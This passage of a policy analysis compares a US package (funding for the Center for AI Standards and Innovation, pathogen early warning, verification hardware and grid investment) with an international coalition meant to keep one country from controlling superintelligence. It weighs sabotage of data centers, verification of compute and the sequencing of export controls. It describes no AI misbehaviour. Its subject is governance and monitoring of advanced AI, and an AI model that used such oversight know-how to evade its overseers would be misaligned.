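The American package is easier to start and to abandon. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and spend $80 million a year on early warning of new pathogens. Test hardware for verification might cost tens of millions. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide are developing such technology. Electricity would cost far more. The Institute for Progress suggests a fund for power lines and generation that could raise $15 billion to $25 billion over five years, mainly from large cloud companies. The grid and most of the defenses would be useful even if AI never fully automated its own development.

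The coalition would address the danger that one country could end up controlling superintelligence, which the American package largely leaves in place. But its likely founders control neither the leading developers nor most of the chips. Britain and France also seem unlikely to sabotage an American data center, because both rely heavily on the United States for their defense. Letting every member intervene also makes a mistake more likely. If each of six members had a 5 percent chance of wrongly attacking a harmless project, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be 26 percent. Putting the computing in a few places would make it easier to monitor, but a single attack could then do more damage.

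The coalition's shared facilities would need verification tools like those the American package would develop, so governments could start by developing these tools under either plan. It is harder to decide whether export controls or talks should come first. Tighter controls would strengthen the United States' position before negotiations, but they would also make China more suspicious of American motives. The United States could reduce that suspicion by announcing, with each new control, what China would have to let inspectors verify to have it lifted.
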